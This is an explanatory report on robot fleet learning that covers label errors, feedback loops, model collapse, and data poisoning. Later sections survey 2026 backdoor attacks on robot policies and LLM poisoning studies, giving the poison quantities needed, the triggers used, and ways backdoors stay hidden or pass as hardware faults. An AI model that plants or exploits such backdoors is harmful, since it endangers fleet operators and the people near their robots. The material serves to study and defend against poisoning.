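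Worst-group training goes further by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever site has the highest loss. In the tray example, it would settle at an error of 0.5 for both customers, whatever their sizes. This protects small customers, but it also gives the most influence to the site that the model fits worst, and the poor fit may be due to a loose camera. With a large network, the method may not help, because the network can fit every training recording almost perfectly. No site then has a high training loss, even if robots at one site will fail on new goods.

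Targeted collection fills gaps in coverage directly, if somebody knows where they are. It can be cheap for simple tasks. In the 2024 study, four people collected all the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon. Sending cars and trained drivers to a new country costs far more.

Wang and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no local driving data. They built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and had copies of the Boston policy practise driving among one another in it. The success rate in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, using 72 hours of computing on a single data-centre processor. The maps don't show how local drivers give way or merge, and the team warns that these results don't mean a policy is ready for real roads.

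A vendor can also keep the model shared but give each site its own code or fine-tuned part. This is the only one of these remedies that removes a conflict without making another customer worse off. However, the vendor has more versions to test, and a small site may have too little data to train its own part well. Automatic adaptation can also help. In the comparison between Boston and Singapore, a method that adjusted the model during use closed 10% to 36% of the gap in path error. *RoCA* (2025) reports that its method of adapting a driving model to a new city usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning, even without labels from that city.

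To choose between these remedies, an operator needs results for each site as well as for the fleet. The main difficulty is the number of trials this takes. In the 2024 study, the water-pouring policy averaged 85% over eight new rooms, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between rooms. The researchers made only five attempts in each room, and with so few, chance alone would produce a spread of about 16 points. It isn't clear from these results whether some rooms were really harder.

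A busy warehouse robot makes enough picks in a day to answer such a question. A small site may need weeks, so problems take longest to confirm for the customers most likely to suffer from skew.

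## Faulty data without an attacker, and how errors carry into the next round

Besides being skewed, a pool can contain recordings that are wrong by accident. The harm they do depends largely on whether different robots' errors point in different directions. Suppose 96 robots contribute equally and each has its own random aiming error, typically 5 mm. The average error is then typically 5/√96, or about 0.5 mm. But if the same bracket sags by 2 mm on every robot, the average error is 2 mm, and a larger fleet doesn't reduce it.

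### Cameras, grippers and crossed messages

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used robots of a single hardware model but notes that such robots still differ in calibration and in how they carry out a movement.

Random camera errors don't cancel as neatly as random aiming errors. Suppose each robot's camera is out of line by a different amount, and a person steers the arms to objects by remote control. The person corrects the movement on the way, so the recorded movement is right but the object's apparent position is wrong. A model trained on these recordings with a squared loss learns to reach only a fraction of the apparent distance from the centre of the table:

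fraction = S² / (S² + C²)

S is the spread (standard deviation) of the objects' true positions and C is the spread of the camera errors. With S = 50 mm and C = 10 mm, the fraction is 0.96, so a robot with a perfect camera stops about 4 mm short of an object 100 mm from the centre. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and adding more robots with similar cameras doesn't remove it. A policy that can compare the gripper with the object in the same image should be less affected.

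Gripper wear biases the data in one direction, because a worn suction cup makes failure more likely. In an invented example, one robot in ten has worn cups. Gripping a package from above succeeds 94% of the time with new cups and 60% with worn ones, while gripping from the side succeeds 92% and 90% of the time. A model with no information about wear learns the averages, 90.6% from above and 91.8% from the side. Every robot then grips from the side, although gripping from above works better for nine robots in ten. After someone replaces the worn cups, the fleet still records few grips from above, so the model gets little data to correct its outdated estimate.

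Faults that stop a robot do less harm to the data than faults that go unnoticed. During the 96-robot day, 22 robots had 30 faults, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its operating time to them. The researchers put more effort into preventing a fault that would have gone unnoticed. When a robot's control program crashes and restarts, a movement computed from the old program's last image can arrive late, and the new program could record it with a different image without any error message. To prevent this, their system tags each message with the identity of the program that sent the image, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one.

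Occasional mismatches between camera images and control commands would probably act as random noise. A constant delay between the two would be worse, because every robot would learn to move late.

### Wrong success labels

The harm from wrong success labels depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose an automatic check or a hurried operator marks 5% of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts, about one in 81 recorded successes is a mislabeled failure. If it succeeds in only 20%, the share is one in six. A method that copies successes is therefore most vulnerable to these errors on new and difficult tasks, where it also has the fewest good examples.

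Correct labels partly dilute scattered mistakes of this kind, but not the errors caused by a blind spot in the check. If a check can't detect that the charger is missing from a closed phone box, every attempt that leaves it out counts as a success. Leaving out the charger also saves time, so robots that skip it finish more episodes and supply more of the data.

Human rescues can mislead the learner even when the label is correct. Suppose a robot is about to drop a teapot, and an operator takes over and finishes the job. Wang and colleagues stored interventions on their 16-robot fleet as ordinary experience, with a reward based on the final outcome. The critic, which estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success, could then overrate a clumsy grip because operators often rescued the robot from it. Its estimate would be reasonable with an operator standing by but too high if the robot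 were working alone.

The team also found that training the critic on rewards several steps ahead worked less well in the live stage, possibly because those steps could start with the robot's movements and end with a person's. They switched to looking one step ahead, which reduces this mixing, but the critic's estimate for the moment of takeover can still reflect the operator's skill.

### Operators of uneven skill

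Remote operators make many mistakes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators attempted each of the five tasks 20 times. Their average success rate was about 81% in the published comparisons, and 75% for packing phones. The final policies averaged 97.3%, so a policy can outperform the people who first taught it, at least if it then learns from its own successful attempts.

One operator's shaky hand adds scattered errors that tend to cancel out across a large team, but errors from a habit the whole team shares do not. If one instructor taught everybody to press down too hard on box lids, more demonstrations from the same team would repeat that error.

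More human corrections aren't always better either. As more robots collected them, success levelled off for charging and packing phones and eventually fell for assembling stools. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to monitor so many robots properly, although the data changed in other ways too.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how differently a policy can respond to data of mixed quality. These are the average step scores on its four long tasks:

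| Task | Expert demonstrations only | Corrections added (HG-DAgger) | Old data of mixed quality, with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making tea | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Making juice | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Making cocktails | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Corrections helped greatly with shoes but not with juice or tea. The last column shows results from reinforcement learning on the 652.5 hours of old recordings, before any live experience. Only 337 of those hours were expert demonstrations. Another 188 came from sessions where people steered the robots into failure, and the rest were successes and failures of earlier policies.

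The mixed data gave better results than the demonstrations alone on all four tasks, because it included outcomes and the learner didn't treat every movement as a good example. The learner also had nearly twice as many hours of data and used a different training method, so this isn't a clean test of data quality. Still, the result suggests that a bad attempt is much less dangerous when it is correctly labeled than when the learner copies it as if it were good.

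### Full stops at stop signs

Tesla's cars first rolled through stop signs because engineers had programmed them to, not because a network had copied drivers. The "rolling stop" function dates to October 2020, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. If the owner had enabled it, a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph when visibility was good, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided to disable the function on 53,822 cars.

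Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted Musk's reply that "there were no safety issues". NHTSA was concerned that entering a junction without stopping could raise the risk of a collision. Fortune (2023) reported a later recall of all 362,758 cars with the Full Self-Driving beta, and NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop.

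An update can't simply switch off a habit learned from drivers the way it can a programmed function. In August 2023, Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's FSD software, which learned to drive from video. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that he said barely 5% of drivers stop completely at stop signs, and that a colleague corrected the figure to 0.5%. InsideEVs attributes the lower figure to Elluswamy, who cited data that Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. During the same drive, the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping.

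Suppose the figure means that one recorded arrival in 200 includes a full stop. Collecting ten times as much data would not change that proportion. To make full stops half of the stop-sign examples used in training, engineers would have to sample each full stop 199 times as often as each rolling stop. To reach 95%, they would have to sample it about 3,800 times as often. Tesla could instead discard the rolling stops, since a fleet of its size would still record enough full stops.

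Choosing only clips of full stops could create a new fault. Drivers probably stop completely more often when another car is crossing, so the chosen clips would contain more cross traffic than usual. The network might then learn to stop for the other car rather than for the sign. The selection would also need full stops at empty junctions, which are likely to be the rarest kind.

Tesla's general method was to have people grade driving clips. Teslarati reported Musk told staff in Buffalo, New York, to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". In *Cars that learn from humans*, a forum copy of Walter Isaacson's account of the project, the engineer Dhaval Shroff says Tesla used human driving only when people "handled a situation well". But passengers give five stars for a smooth ride, and a gentle rolling stop may well be smoother than a full one.

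The two accounts also differ on the amount of data. Teslarati gives 10 million clips by early 2023, while the forum copy gives 10 million frames. At 36 frames a second, 10 million frames would be 77 hours of video, but 10 million ten-second clips would be almost 28,000 hours.

Tesla doesn't treat every unlawful habit as a fault. In its European filing, it asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 samples in which the system had done so, and reports that the car stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases. By this standard, speeding is acceptable when most nearby drivers are speeding too. The company and the regulator have to decide which common habits a car should copy, because the recordings alone can't be used to determine that.

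### How a model shapes its next training set

Cars with the same weights tend to make the same mistake in the same place. In 2025, NHTSA investigated reports of Teslas running red lights and entering opposing lanes with Full Self-Driving engaged. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the problem might be repeatable. When cars share a model, the fleet's records can therefore fill with many copies of one mistake, although the Joppa incidents don't show that training data caused the errors.

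The current model determines which positions the robots get into and which attempts succeed, and its performance affects whether people keep using it. It therefore helps produce the data that trains the next model. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data it is supposed to predict.

### Learning only from successes

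Training only on successful attempts under-represents the tasks at which a robot often fails. Suppose a robot tries to pick up 80 cartons and 20 crisp bags, and succeeds with 95% of the cartons and 50% of the bags. The training data then contains 76 carton picks and 10 bag picks, so bags make up about 12% of the examples, compared with 20% of the attempts.

Training each new policy on the previous one's successes can also narrow the robot's methods. Suppose a policy uses one grip for 70% of attempts, with a 90% success rate, and another for the remaining 30%, with a 60% success rate. If each new policy copies the successes in proportion, the second grip's share falls to 22%, then 16%, then 11%. This is an improvement if the first grip is always better, but if a few items need the second grip and the model can't recognise them, it is losing the only method that works for them.

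*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a theoretical argument that copying successes should help anyway. The proof is based on how the probability of success changes as the policy changes. Failed attempts count as zero in that calculation, which leaves an average over the successful ones. Making the movements in successful attempts slightly more likely is therefore a step towards more success.

The proof covers one small step and assumes that the successes come from the current policy. In the experiment with 16 robots, which used many steps and also drew on older successes, copying all successes equally made the policy worse. Narrowing could explain the drop, but the researchers measured only success, not how varied the movements were.

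### Labels that a model has made

If a model helps to label its own training data, some of its errors return as correct answers. Suppose the labels keep a fraction k of the current model's error, and a fault in the labelling software adds another 1 mm each round:

new error = 1 + k × old error

If the model starts with no error and k is 0.5, the error is 1 mm after the first round, 1.5 mm after the second and 1.75 mm after the third. It approaches 2 mm. With k = 0.9, it approaches 10 mm. With k = 1, it grows by 1 mm every round without limit.

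Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and that otherwise it may never settle. They call the model it settles on stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces. A stable model can still be bad. In the example with k = 0.5, a model with an error of 2 mm receives labels with the same error, so it fits them perfectly and its training loss does not reveal the error.

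Amazon's practice of sending low-confidence images to people is only a partial defence, because confident errors can still return as labels.

The critic used by Wang and colleagues also learns partly from its own estimates. As training went on, its predicted scores became less spread out, and the method then used a more optimistic point in the spread. Consistent labels can narrow the spread even when they are wrong, so a narrower spread isn't evidence of accuracy. The team limited overestimation by training two versions of the critic and using the lower score. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which gave the critic an outside check.

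### Users who switch the system off

People tend to stop using a robot where it works badly. Suppose a small site supplies 10% of a fleet's data, and its staff halve their use of the robot after each round because it keeps failing, while use at the other sites stays the same. After one round, the small site supplies 5 episodes instead of 10 for every 90 from the others, so its share falls to 5/95, or 5.3%. After another round, its share falls to 2.5/92.5, or 2.7%.

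In the earlier example of two warehouses with identical trays, this would raise the small site's error from 90% of the gap between the two correct positions to 95% and then 97%, so the staff would have even less reason to use the robot.

The fleet's average success rate can rise at the same time. If robots succeed in 95% of attempts elsewhere and 60% at the small site, the average starts at 91.5%. With the new shares, it rises to 93.2% and then 94.1% because failures make up a smaller part of the record. The robots have not improved at any site.

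Tesla cautions in its European filing that driving conditions could influence where and when drivers engage Full Self-Driving, "introducing potential selection effects". The caution concerns comparisons of crash rates, but the same choices affect which interventions Tesla can collect. If drivers turn the system off before a difficult junction, Tesla gets no recording of how it would have failed there.

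Cars are less exposed to this than warehouse robots, because a Tesla in shadow mode can still record disagreements between the model and the driver while its owner drives through the junction by hand, whereas a picking robot that staff have switched off records nothing. Staff may also switch a robot off because they have less work or don't want it there, so a drop in use doesn't always mean the model is performing badly.

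### What keeps errors from growing

Research on *model collapse* suggests that old data is an important safeguard. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. Models that train on the output of earlier models lose variety, starting with rare values. A simple version fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from the curve, and fits the next curve to those values alone. Each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

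The result changes if the old data stays in the pool, as Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024. In a simple linear model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's data replaced the previous data, but it never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-round value when new data was added to the old.

Keeping old recordings also slows the decline in the small site's share of the data. After two rounds of halved use, that share is 6.1% (17.5 out of 287.5) if the pool keeps everything, compared with 2.7% if the learner uses only the latest round. But keeping everything also keeps old mistakes in the training data, such as a demonstration of pressing too hard on a lid.

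Unlike the models in most research on collapse, robots act in the physical world. A dropped box is a failure whatever the policy predicted, whereas a language model's output doesn't come with evidence of whether it is true. A loop with reliable outcome labels should therefore be less likely to collapse than one that trains on unchecked output, but these labels don't help with situations the robots no longer meet.

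Human interventions add data where the current policy is weak, which partly offsets the loss of difficult cases. They work only while people keep using the robot and watching it. Failures can also direct training towards what the robot finds hard, even if the policy never copies them. The robot fleets of 2026 combine these safeguards differently:

| Fleet | Human corrections during live learning | Older data in the mix | Use of failures |
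|---|---|---|---|
| *SOP* | Yes | Old demonstrations are 20% to 80% of each task's examples | Examples of bad actions, in the version with RECAP |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Old recordings are about half of each batch | Lower scores for movements that lead to failure |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Only in preparing the starting policy | A moving window of recent successes, without the original demonstrations | Choosing which successes to practise |

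People steered the robots for about 80% of the hours in the old recordings that Wang and colleagues used. If the learner samples these recordings evenly, about 40% of each batch remains human-steered data however long the loop runs, which should strongly limit drift.

The 96-robot fleet had no such anchor in its data. The original demonstrations and corrections still influenced the policy through its starting weights, but later training could gradually override their influence. The main defence was to train the policy on stretches of successful attempts that resembled recent failures. With 16 robots packing phones, success fell from 86.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the extra second of movement on either side of each matching stretch, and to 70.8% when past failures lost their influence on training too quickly.

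This defence also works only if the fleet has recorded a success to copy. The researchers suggest that fleets of eight made the stool and phone policies worse because those fleets may not have recorded enough different successes to match their failures. If no robot has yet overcome a failure, the policy can only learn from the nearest available success, which may not include the missing skill.

The three fleets' results come from hours of live learning. They are good evidence that these methods can improve a policy over a day, but a warehouse may gradually stop using its robots over months, which experiments this short would not show. The paper on the 96-robot experiment lists longer deployments as future work.

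## Deliberate poisoning through part of the fleet

Someone who deliberately poisons a shared model can choose the situation in which the model goes wrong and leave every other recording correct, whereas a loose camera corrupts recordings of whatever is in front of it.

### Who can write to the training set

Anyone who affects a recording before the learner samples it can affect the shared model, but some people control more of the recording than others. They may be able to alter the scene, the action the policy might copy, the outcome label, or the robot identity that engineers would use to trace the recording.

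| Who | What they can alter | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a car or robot | The scene, and the action if the model copies how they drive | Upload triggers, which skip most moments, and people who grade clips |
| Staff at a customer's site | The scene, their own corrections, and any outcome they enter by hand | Automatic outcome checks, and the sampling weight of the site |
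| A remote operator or labeller | The action or the outcome label, often for many robots | A second person's review, if there is one |
| Someone who stages scenes in front of robots | Only the scene | Upload triggers, and labels based on what happened afterwards |
| An intruder who controls some robots | All of these, including the robot's identity | Only the checks on the central servers |

When Tesla's network learns from driving, a car's owner supplies both the picture and the label. But an owner who wanted to poison the network would struggle to supply enough bad data, because one car records a tiny part of what the fleet records and the owner can't make it send a particular clip.

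A customer may run dozens of robots at one site, and if it shares a pool of training data with competitors, it may have a motive to poison that data. It could introduce errors in handling goods that it doesn't normally stock, so that its own robots would seldom repeat them. Sensors limit what its staff can fake. For example, if they report a dropped parcel as delivered, a barcode scan at the destination will show that it didn't arrive. But the staff can still choose which goods to put in front of a robot and how to correct it.

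Remote operators can poison the shared model most directly, because HG-DAgger and RECAP both treat operators' corrections as good actions. A malicious operator who helps robots at several sites also spreads the bad recordings across many robots, so no single robot looks suspicious.

People who stage scenes have the least control over the training data, because the robot or driver responds normally and the labels are accurate, but they can still create a false association. If somebody stepped into the road beside a certain poster whenever a Tesla approached, the clips would correctly show drivers braking, and the network might learn to brake for the poster, just as it might accidentally learn to brake for moving branches.

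Upload triggers run on the robot, so they don't stop an intruder who controls its software. The intruder may not need the robot to move, because existing recordings can be altered. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, made their poisoned episodes this way, using copies of existing recordings. Where robots send model updates instead of recordings, an intruder could tamper with the updates.

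An attacker may not need access to the fleet. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a hypothetical company that sells recordings of remotely operated robots. The company's changes to the video were hard to see, and a robot could safely be trained to copy the recordings directly. The harm appeared only when a world model, a network like Tesla's simulator, generated new training data from the altered frames. The team demonstrated a complete attack on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only a proof of concept for a VLA, and assumed that the attacker had full access to the world model. A fleet learning loop that trains on generated scenes, as Tesla says its loop can, might be vulnerable to a similar attack.

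*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes another route for poisoning, through the files a simulator uses to determine where objects' surfaces are and when objects touch.

### Why a backdoor needs so little data

Poisoning can make a model worse in general, wrong about one kind of object, or wrong only when a particular cue is present. The amount of poisoned data each attack needs depends on how much the correct recordings dilute it.

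Suppose a pool holds 100,000 recordings of robots placing parcels on a tray, and an attacker has supplied 100 in which the robot puts the parcel 20 mm too far to the left. If those 100 show ordinary parcels, they make up 0.1% of the data on such parcels. With the squared loss used earlier, the model learns to place ordinary parcels 0.02 mm too far to the left, which nobody would notice. To shift every parcel by 5 mm, the attacker would have to supply a quarter of the pool. Degrading the model's performance in general therefore takes a lot of data, unless the sampling weights favour the attacker's robots. It also lowers the fleet's average success rate, so operators are likely to notice.

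A targeted error takes fewer poisoned recordings. If all 100 poisoned recordings show one unusual product, and the pool has only 300 correct recordings of it, the error for that product is 100/400 × 20 mm = 5 mm. Robots make this error whenever they handle the product, so anyone who tests that product can find it.

A backdoor needs the least poisoned data, because the attacker picks a cue that rarely occurs in honest data. Suppose all 100 poisoned recordings show a parcel with a certain sticker, and only five correct recordings include that sticker. The error for stickered parcels is then 100/105 × 20, or about 19 mm, and the error for other parcels is zero. If 5,000 correct recordings had included the sticker, the error would have been only 0.4 mm. A larger fleet therefore protects well against backdoors that use common cues but very little against those that use rare ones, because a million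 more recordings without the sticker wouldn't correct what the model has learned about it.

The calculation assumes that the model already distinguishes stickered parcels from plain ones. A network first has to learn that the sticker matters by training on enough poisoned recordings, and we can't work out by arithmetic how many that takes.

### Four attacks on real robot arms

Four papers from 2026 describe backdoors planted in robot policies and tested on physical arms. Bühler and Schutera used a nonsense word in the instruction as the cue. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the position of the arm's joints at the start of the task. Both attacks changed only the training data.

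The attacks in the other two papers also changed how the model trained, which a fleet's customers and operators normally can't do. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used an innocent-looking phrase as the cue and controlled how the robot failed. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an extra object in the scene, which made the robot abandon its instructions and do a task the attacker had chosen. The table gives the results on real robot arms.

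| | Bühler and Schutera | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolVLA | Five models, including SmolVLA and OpenVLA | π0.5 | π0.5 |
| Tasks | Placing a toy brick | Five, such as opening a drawer | Moving an eggplant or a cup | Four, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl |
| Poisoned data | 3 episodes added to 320 | 10% of the recordings | Share not given | 2 recordings for every 200 clean ones |
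| Changes to the training method | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| With the cue | 0 of 90 attempts succeeded | 89.5% to 98.3% of attempts failed | 93.3% to 100% failed in the chosen way | 46 of 80 completed the attacker's task |
| Without the cue | About half succeeded, as before poisoning | Success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points | 93.3% and 100% succeeded | 48 of 80 succeeded, against 50 of 80 before poisoning |

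Even without poisoning, adding the nonsense word to an ordinary instruction lowered the success rate of Bühler and Schutera's model from about half to 27.8%. A single poisoned episode lowered the success rate with the word to 6.7%, although the arm still moved roughly as it should. With three poisoned episodes, the arm went to a fixed position and stayed there. That behaviour is convincing evidence of a backdoor because it matches what the poisoned episodes taught. The drop after one episode is weaker evidence because the researchers trained only one model for each amount of poison, and training runs vary.

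Each of their models also made only 30 attempts with ordinary instructions. At a success rate near 50%, that is too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points, so the attack may have been easier to notice than it seemed.

Guo and colleagues counted any failure as a success for the attack. ACT, the least reliable of their five models, failed in 15% to 20% of ordinary attempts before any poisoning, so some of its failures with the cue would have happened anyway. Their main results don't show how often an unpoisoned model fails from the altered starting position. They looked for small changes in position, so the position alone is less likely to have caused most of the failures. But they had only 100 recordings for each task, and a model trained on so few may be sensitive to where it starts.

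Guo and colleagues also tested two older attacks that rely on visible objects. On the same arm, these made the robot fail in 36% to 76% of attempts, depending on the task and model. The researchers attribute the attacks' weaker results to changes in lighting and viewpoint. Identical robots set to the same joint angles take the same position at every site, so a starting position might work better than a sticker as a trigger across a fleet. Someone still has to put the robot into that position, and the researchers imagine a maintenance technician who resets the joints as part of the job.

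A customer could use the same effect for a legitimate purpose. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owner could plant a recognisable response to a secret starting position, then check whether a model shows it. In their tests, the secret position ranked first among the candidates about 97% of the time. A retailer might use this method to discover that a vendor had trained on recordings the contract excluded.

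### Breaking a task is easier than taking it over

In simulation, Huang and colleagues replaced five of 500 demonstrations with poisoned ones. One poisoned model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts with the cue and still succeeded in 95.2% of ordinary attempts. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the poisoned models completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average.

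That success depended on more than the five demonstrations. The researchers also tested two older attacks that only mix poisoned demonstrations with clean ones, using the same 1% share. The better of the two completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of attempts on average. The robots nearly always reached towards the attacker's object but usually failed at a later step, such as setting it down.

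Under the simpler attacks, robots still failed at their original task in 70% to 94% of attempts when the cue was present, depending on the model and the attack. Without the cue, their success rate was about nine percentage points lower than that of clean models, a drop an operator might notice. This comparison is rough, though, because Huang and colleagues took the clean models' figures from other publications.

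Much of the improvement came from redesigning the attacker's object to draw the model's attention, which required full access to the model. When the object kept its original appearance, the model completed the attacker's task in only 20.4% of attempts, even with the special training method. An attacker inside a company might have that access, but a warehouse worker who only uses the robots wouldn't, unless the model's weights were public.

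Similar caution applies to the figures from the real arm. The poisoned policy failed at its original task in 72 of 80 attempts with the cue, but the clean policy had failed in 30 of 80 without it. The 46 attempts in which the arm picked up the wrong cup and placed it on a plate are better evidence that the attacker's task had replaced the original one.

Liu and colleagues aimed for less dramatic failures. Their robots closed or opened the gripper too early, grasped beside the object, or let go in the wrong place. These look like ordinary faults. A warehouse manager who saw a robot grasp 3 cm to one side would probably call for a new gripper or a recalibration, and might never suspect the training data.

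They also tested whether poisoned data could teach such failures without a change to the training method, and the results depended strongly on the model. In simulation, π0.5 produced the chosen failure in 80% to 100% of attempts with the cue. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, grasped or released in the wrong place in 52% to 98% of attempts, but it mistimed the gripper in the chosen way in at most 23%.

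Poisoning more of the data didn't reliably make the attack more successful. In a separate test of early closing with OpenVLA-OFT, the chosen failure occurred in 82.4% of attempts with 30% of the data poisoned, 10.2% with 50%, and 93.2% with 90%. The smallest share tested was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who controls one robot in a hundred.

### Does the number of recordings matter, or their share?

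Members of the community around LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, share recordings of their own robots. Bühler and Schutera used only their own recordings, but they wanted to know what a stranger could do to a shared collection like this one. The LeRobot collection held about 22,900 episodes, and they estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes to make up 1% of it. That estimate assumes the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number is enough, three poisoned episodes might work, however large the collection grew.

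For language models, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included some documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 of these documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

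The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned existing models, which fits the sticker calculation. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The idea that a few hundred recordings could poison a robot fleet of any size is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The robot results above come from datasets of fixed size, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned recordings from the effect of their share of the dataset. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than carrying a cup to a plate. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that they do, since a few recordings could break a task far more easily than redirect it.

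A robot episode also differs from a document in that it contains many moments to train on, and training may sample it repeatedly. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the planted behaviour. If so, three episodes with a high sampling weight could be more effective at planting it than 30 with a low one. A visual cue may also take more examples to learn than a phrase, because a sticker looks different to each camera while a phrase is always the same sequence of characters.

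The evidence is mixed even for language models. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model with 7 billion weights needed 3% poisoned data for a reliable backdoor, while one with 13 billion needed at least 5% and one with 30 billion needed at least 10%. That attack used a more complicated cue and a different task, which may explain why larger models were harder to poison.

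### From a training file to a live loop

The robot results above all come from researchers poisoning models they had trained themselves, not from real attacks. The closest example to a real case that Bühler and Schutera mention is the chatbot Grok, which they say responded to malicious text that people had scattered across the internet. Their source is a social media post. These works document no attack on a robot fleet, but that is only weak reassurance, because a company might mistake an attack for a hardware fault or keep it quiet.

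The experiments also put the poisoned recordings straight into a fine-tuning set. In a live fleet, those recordings would first have to get through upload, labelling and sampling, and the planted behaviour would then have to persist through later rounds of training, but the experiments tested almost none of this.

This amount of poison is plausible for a small fleet. In the 96-robot experiment, an average robot supplied about 1% of the episodes, the same share that was poisoned in the smallest of these attacks. That would be about 100 episodes in a day. A single car among millions would supply a negligible share, even if Tesla uploaded all of its recordings.

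Upload triggers could work for or against the attacker. If a trigger keeps one moment in 1,000 at random, someone who needs three poisoned recordings in the pool would have to stage about 3,000. If it instead keeps half of all moments in which the driver and the network disagree, six staged disagreements would be enough. A loop that selects rare events is more likely to pass poisoned recordings to the learner, because they tend to be unusual. But they may also be more likely to reach a human reviewer, who could notice that something is odd. Amazon, for example, has people label images that are difficult for its software.

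Outcome labels are a more serious obstacle. A policy trained only on successful attempts never learns to copy a drop marked as a failure. The attacker has to get the drop marked as a success, present it as a human correction, or choose a behaviour that the sensors can't recognise as wrong. For example, grasping a box by a fragile corner might be marked as a success every time.

The sampling rules in the 2026 fleets could have opposite effects on poisoned data. The filter in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would probably discard a planted correction that contradicts everything the model has learned, while the rule in *SOP* could sample more of the poisoned data. But a handful of episodes would barely change a task's average loss, so the *SOP* rule would mainly help an attacker who already controlled much of one task's data. Poisoned data recorded early in a live session could also have more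 influence, because the store of live data is still small.

Later training on clean data seems to weaken a backdoor slowly. Huang and colleagues gave one of their poisoned models 1,000 steps of clean training, and the share of attempts with the cue in which it performed the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 77.4%. After 5,000 steps the share was still 73.4%, and the model had also become worse at ordinary tasks. Souly and colleagues also saw a gradual decline, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data.

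Unlike these tests, a live loop may never train on clean data alone. If the pool keeps everything, the learner keeps sampling the poisoned recordings in every round. A moving window of recent data, like the one in the 96-robot experiment, eventually drops them, but the model may retain what it learned from them.

Using a backdoor may help to remove it. Each time a robot drops a stickered parcel, the fleet records a failure with the sticker in view, and a person who steps in provides a correct example. Enough of these examples would outweigh the poisoned data. An unused backdoor is not corrected this way, and ordinary work may not reveal it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoned language models that write computer commands. After every later stage of training, the planted command appeared in 0.0% of responses to ordinary requests. An attacker who saves a backdoor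 for one important occasion would therefore be harder to counter than one who uses it every day.

### False reports of failure

Attackers might also influence a model without planting bad movements, by lying about when their robots fail. With the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, failure reports partly determine which successful movements the whole fleet practises. This risk is an inference from how failure-guided sampling works, and the experiments above did not test it.

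That control grows as the fleet improves. Suppose 96 robots make 100 attempts each, and one of them reports every attempt as a failure. If the other 95 fail 20% of the time, they report 1,900 failures, and the dishonest robot's 100 are 5% of the total. If the others fail only 2% of the time, they report 190, and the dishonest robot's share rises to about a third. That robot would then direct about a third of the extra practice, despite making only about 1% of the attempts.

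False failure reports alone would mostly waste training time, because the policy would still copy only successful movements. They might lead the fleet to practise an easy step and neglect a difficult one. The danger is greater if the pool already contains a harmful movement that someone has marked as a success, because false failures resembling it could make the learner sample it much more often. In the 96-robot experiment, human operators marked every outcome, so a false report would have required a dishonest operator or access to the system that stored the marks. A warehouse that relies on automatic failure reports would have to trust the robots' own software.

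## Checking and limiting data before it is used

An intruder who controls one robot's software could send recordings under the names of fifty other robots. Signed uploads are meant to prevent this. Each robot holds a secret key, ideally inside a chip that never releases it, and uses the key to compute a signature from each recording. The server checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one frame after signing. If the signed contents include a serial number for the recording, the server can also reject a second copy of an old recording.

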